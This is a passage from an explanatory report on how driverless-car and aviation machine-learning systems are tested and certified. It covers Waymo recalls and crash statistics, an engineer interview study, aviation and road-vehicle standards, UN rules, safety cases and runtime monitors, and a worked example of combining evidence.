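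The incidents were still dangerous. In a letter that Government Technology quotes, the Austin school district described a car that passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. NHTSA had opened an investigation after a media report of a similar incident.

A simulated school bus alone might not have exposed the fault. The test would also have needed surrounding traffic that led the new software to treat the car as an obstruction, and testers would have had to repeat the test for each release.

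Waymo validated its fix before installing it, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The later incidents may have other causes, which NHTSA is trying to identify. Whatever the cause, the validation did not establish that the cars would reliably wait for stopped school buses.

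### Floodwater, closed lanes and a hidden officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, the software could slow down for potentially impassable water instead of stopping. Waymo kept its cars away from roads with a high flood risk while it developed a permanent remedy.

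Failures in freeway construction zones proved harder to fix. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

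Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

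These incidents came in clusters, probably because cars with the same software encountered the same closures. A calculation that treats every mile as an independent test would therefore underestimate the chance of several failures on one day.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, concerning police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car moved off because the intersection looked clear, and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car might have passed a test in which the officer stayed visible throughout, so a tester would have had to hide the officer at the right moment to expose the fault.

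In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Kinds of cause

Several of these failures had more than one cause, so they appear more than once in the table.

| Kind of cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Pedestrian away from a crosswalk in Tempe; flooded road |
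| Misread sensor data | Changing labels in Tempe; Cruise's "side impact"; unrecognised construction zones |
| Unforeseen sequence or combination of events | Pedestrian thrown in front of the Cruise car; utility pole; school buses; hidden officer |
| Situation absent from the tests | Unknown |

The last row is unknown because Waymo's filings on school buses, floods and construction zones describe the faults and remedies but not the earlier tests. The tests probably included lane closures, since these are so common, but not the particular layouts or competing hazards that the software mishandled.

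Most of these situations are easy to describe, unlike the tiny regions of failing inputs that random noise misses. Small random variations on scenarios the cars had already passed would probably not have produced them. Formal verification would not have caught the missing requirements either, because it can only prove properties that someone has written down.

In these records, the investigators and companies describe faults in whole driving systems, including rules and priorities that people chose, without singling out neural networks. Learned components may have contributed to the misread sensor data.

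### The case for driverless safety

Road data also provide strong evidence in favour of driverless cars. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports growth of about 50 million miles a quarter. In five metropolitan areas, Waymo recorded 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers there. Waymo reports that this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%, and that it had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

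Those rates imply about 182 injury crashes. If crashes are independent, a count of 182 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 156 to 210, or a reduction of 79% to 85%. The result for serious injuries is less precise because it is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Its interval is a reduction of 85% to 99%. Both intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for any error in the estimate for human drivers.

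Other studies have found results in the same direction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives more results from the second, peer-reviewed comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison in July 2026.

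| Study | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property damage claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes, 68% fewer crashes overall |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes |

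TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS study found overall crash rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because the Waymo rate is based on about 64 crashes, chance variation alone gives the 68% reduction a range of 60% to 76%.

The insurance study also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, and Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims and 86% fewer property damage claims. This partly answers an objection reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Critics say that Waymo's new cars, with their expensive sensors, are compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the figures mainly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking.

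The human estimate also includes a 32% adjustment for injury crashes that people never report to the police, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75%. Clubic also notes that the cars often drive empty between trips, which may lower the number of injuries. The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, a difference that the average over all cities does not show.

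### What the mileage supports

Waymo's cars have injured people considerably less often than human drivers would have on the same city streets. The estimated human rate would have to be more than five times too high to reverse that conclusion. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets, so the result does not extend to freeways. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the areas where Waymo operates have almost no snow, and that the comparison does not account for every difference, such as the time of day.

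A low crash rate also does not show that any particular fault is absent. The school-bus fault caused no known collisions, so it does not appear in the crash statistics. According to Infobae, Koopman criticizes safety dashboards because their combined figures can play down unusual cases and minor incidents. Raw counts, however, can overstate the danger. Waymo reported 797 crashes to the federal government in six months, but the federal definition covers any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, considers current data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

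The record also combines many software versions. Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/N rule, each new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. The fleet could drive that far in less than four weeks at its current rate. Showing something similar for deaths would take 275 million miles, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That would take the fleet more than 16 months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

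The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began installing the fix. Since the fault caused no known collisions, a four-week check of serious-injury crashes would not have found it.

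## Practice and regulation: what engineers and certifiers accept as evidence

Manufacturers have to decide whether to release a driving system long before it has covered enough miles to measure its rate of fatal crashes. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how engineers make that decision, using interviews with nine people who develop or test such systems. They came from nine companies in six countries, and seven of the companies have more than 1,000 employees. Each video interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes and covered the person's testing methods, acceptance criteria and main difficulties. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped them into themes.

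### What the engineers reported

The interviewees judged a simulator by whether it suited its purpose. A simulator good enough to test path planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and real sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. The interviewees therefore use simulation to test large numbers of scenarios and dangerous situations, and use real hardware, test tracks and public roads to test effects such as communication delays.

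Results may also fail to carry over from the developer's computer to the car. One engineer described networks that behave differently after they are converted and compressed to run on the vehicle's smaller computer. Companies respond by doing extra integration work and then rerunning the simulations. Rerunning them can expose large differences but may miss rare ones, as in Chen and colleagues' compiler experiments.

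No interviewee reported a reliable way to tell when testing is sufficient. One interviewee's company releases its system in stages, each with a mileage target. By the 3/N rule, a stage of 100,000 miles without a serious failure supports only the claim that such failures occur less than once per 33,000 miles. Two interviewees rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear, and two said that time and resources affect how much they test. The interviewees also offered no generally effective way to reproduce intermittent failures, define "safe enough", or argue that a learned system is safe. The paper does not report formal verification among the methods used, but the interviewers asked about testing, so some of the companies may use it.

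Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts, and they did not observe any testing or inspect company records. Even a random sample of nine companies would have about a 39% chance of missing a practice that one company in ten uses. The interviews therefore can't show how common a practice is. They are better evidence that the problems exist, since engineers have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own work.

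### Aviation: software levels and failure rates

Rules for large aircraft classify malfunctions by their worst effect and set a target probability for each class. DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for aircraft software, uses the same classes but sets no failure rate for software. It assigns each program a level and requires more evidence at higher levels. The last column of the table applies the 3/N rule to the targets.

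| Software level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 (guide value) | 3,000 |

A hundred simulators running in real time could complete the hours for level C in 125 days. Level B would take them 34 years.

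Under DO-178C, engineers trace every requirement to the code and test it. They also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, to find code that no requirement explains. Coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because every input passes through the same multiplications and additions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage.

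Under DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, a proof can replace some of the tests. The applicant must justify that the proof method is sound and must still run tests on the aircraft's own computer. If a verifier replaces tests, the applicant must also show that it is reliable, a process called tool qualification. This is difficult, since most of the verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer. The applicant must also state the requirement mathematically. Engineers can do this for a small network such as those in ACAS Xu, but nobody can express "recognise every runway" as a condition on pixels.

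### EASA's guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its expectations for machine learning in a series of concept papers, which are not yet binding rules. In the second, from March 2024, EASA says applicants should test whether a network's output remains stable under disturbances they expect in operation, such as sensor noise. The tests should cover the whole operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system may operate, and applicants should repeat them on the version that will run on the aircraft.

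A separate EASA objective covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs. EASA calls formal methods promising for this objective but says they seem limited to local evaluations in research so far. That is too pessimistic for ACAS Xu, where proofs cover whole ranges of inputs, but fair for networks that process camera images.

EASA puts more weight on proof when developers convert a trained network to run on the aircraft's computer. It expects them to need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that the conversion preserved the network's properties. Showing this would address the differences the interviewed engineer described.

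The guidance also calls for performance results that cover every pair of operating conditions. A test set can satisfy this without combining low sun, a wet runway and worn markings in one test, as long as each pair appears in some test. It could therefore miss a failure that requires all three.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. Comments closed on 12 August. The formal rules are also unfinished. EASA (2026) published a first proposal in November 2025, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second, due in 2026, would apply it to particular areas of aviation. For now, developers know the objectives better than the accepted ways to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*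 (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use.

### The joint standard and the American approach

SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. The draft excludes levels A and B. The committee presents this exclusion as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology, but the cut-off also falls close to the limit of what testing can demonstrate.

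The committee calls its approach performance-based, with thresholds and accepted error rates, so it does not require proof that a network never fails. It planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the draft concentrates on the development process and not enough on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error and sensitivity to input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them. So far, the FAA has worked case by case. With Collins Aerospace, it agreed on acceptable evidence for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network needs only level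 D because pilots can ignore its suggestions.

### Standards for road vehicles

In the car industry, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Bensalem and colleagues explain that the newer ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, from performance limits or an incomplete specification. For example, a neural network that processes camera images may work as built but not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Under the standard, manufacturers should make the known hazards acceptably rare and search for unknown ones, so they use testing to reduce and estimate the remaining risk.

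ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to artificial intelligence in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. It calls for a reasoned argument that the remaining errors of a learned component do not create an unreasonable risk, supported by evidence about training data, testing and monitoring during use. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers autonomous products as a whole. It lists the topics that a manufacturer's safety argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no minimum mileage. Neither document has a general requirement for formal verification of the network.

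### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the same requirements passed in two votes because countries belong to different treaties. One vote created a regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's approvals. The other added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China but does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote.

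The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor their vehicles after release. They must also submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The Japanese co-chair of the working group said during drafting that the rules depend more on this argument and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

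Simulated results count as evidence only if the simulator meets credibility criteria. UN guidelines from 2022 list five properties to assess: what the simulator can model, how accurately it reproduces reference data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skill its users need, and whether it suits the intended test. The last property reflects the interviewees' view that a simulator can be adequate for one purpose but not another.

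A credibility assessment still depends on which cases the assessors compare. In the small-car experiments, an assessor who compared only runs on the easier course would have approved a simulator that was wrong about both driving systems on the harder one. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

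### Safety cases, runtime monitors and fallbacks

A safety case starts with one broad claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe in this city", and divides it into narrower claims until direct evidence can support each one. It also states the assumptions that connect them. Some engineers draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation, with lines linking each claim to its evidence. One interviewee in Song and colleagues' study uses this notation but still finds it hard to define what the top claim should require.

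Part of the evidence can concern safeguards such as runtime monitors, which are programs that check the system while it is in use. Their main weakness, according to *Science of Safe AI*, is that the correct answers aren't available during operation. A monitor can't look up whether the camera has missed a pedestrian, so it relies on indirect signs, such as a disagreement between camera and radar or an image unlike the training data.

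When the monitor detects a problem, it can hand control to a fallback, which might stop the car. The fallback is usually a simpler system that engineers can verify, and it can count as evidence only if it is active. Volvo's emergency braking was not active in the Tempe crash. Limits on use also support part of the claim, because they keep a system out of conditions where the evidence is weak. Waymo used such a limit when it stopped freeway trips.

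### An example: a collision-avoidance network

Suppose a company wants to show that a small unmanned aircraft will collide with other traffic less than once in 100,000 flight hours. A network like those in ACAS Xu gives the avoidance advice. A monitor checks the sensor data and can switch to a conventional fallback program. This example uses invented numbers to show how the kinds of evidence combine.

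| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The network never advises "clear of conflict" anywhere in a stated range of dangerous positions and speeds | Whether the sensor readings are right and the other advice is useful |
| Proof and tests on the flight computer | The installed program keeps the proved property | Whether the property is the right one |
| Random-noise tests | Sensor noise like that recorded in flight rarely changes the advice | Larger errors and deliberate interference |
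| Simulated encounters | Following the advice avoids collisions in the modelled traffic | Whether the model matches real traffic |
| Fault injection | The monitor detects bad sensor data | Faults unlike the injected ones |
| Limit on use | The aircraft does not fly in heavy rain | Whether operators obey the limit |

The company draws 300,000 encounters at random from its traffic model and simulates them without a collision. By the 3/N rule, the collision probability is below 1 in 100,000 encounters. If the aircraft has one such encounter every ten hours, the collision rate is at most 0.1 per 100,000 hours.

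Flight records show that the sensors produce a serious error about once in 1,000 hours. The company injects 300 such errors, chosen at random, and the monitor detects them all, so it misses fewer than 1%. The aircraft therefore flies with an undetected error at most once in 100,000 hours. These cases use up the whole allowance if the company cautiously counts each one as a collision, and the total of 1.1 exceeds it.

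Suppose half of the sensor errors occur in heavy rain. Banning flights in heavy rain would then halve the rate of undetected errors and lower the total to 0.6, leaving 0.4 for failures of the fallback. The fallback takes over about once in 2,000 hours, so it may fail in at most one takeover in 125, and the company must support that limit with separate evidence. Simulating ten times as many encounters would lower the 0.6 only to 0.51, because most of the risk comes from the sensors.

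The encounter bound and the monitor bound each hold with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence if the company knows the other rates exactly. The proof excludes one kind of bad advice for every input in its range, including inputs that the traffic model almost never produces, but it adds no number to the sum.

### Probability or proof

Bensalem and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees are the realistic goal for learned components, particularly in perception. Part of their case is that verifiers scale badly and many requirements have no formal specification. Some errors are also unavoidable. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's generalisation error as the total probability, in use, of all the inputs it gets wrong:

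G = Σ O(x), summed over every input x that the network misclassifies,

where O(x) is the probability of input x in the operational profile. They divide this error into three parts. Estimation error arises because training did not find the best weights for the chosen network design, and approximation error because even the best weights for that design are imperfect. The third part, Bayes error, comes from inputs that are themselves ambiguous. If careful people disagree evenly about 1% of images, such as distant shapes in fog, every classifier will be wrong on at least 0.5% of all images. More training can't reduce this part, though better sensors might.

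They propose to measure such errors statistically for each component and then work out their effect on the whole system, because an error rate per image does not by itself measure the system's safety. O'Kelly and colleagues' doubts about writing a property for a whole car also support the statistical approach.

One argument for requiring proof or a verified fallback is that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates that the most critical functions need, as Butler and Finelli showed. A statistical guarantee also assumes an input distribution, which can change after release and which an attacker will ignore. One answer is a simple, conventionally verified backup, as Zhao and colleagues suggested. Aviation regulators are more cautious. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning in level A or B components and doesn't lower the required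 level merely because a network is part of a larger system.

The argument for proof is strong for decisions based on a few measurements, because verifiers can already prove or disprove properties of networks the size of those in ACAS Xu. In perception, even a verified fallback needs statistical evidence, because a proof that an emergency brake responds correctly to an obstacle assumes that a sensor has detected it. The fallback has an easier task, since it only needs to detect that something is in the way, not identify it. But a sensitive detector also raises false alarms, which were Uber's reason for delaying braking in Tempe. The fallback must also have a safe action available. A car can usually stop, though stopping on a freeway creates a new danger, while an aircraft's fallback must keep it flying until it lands.
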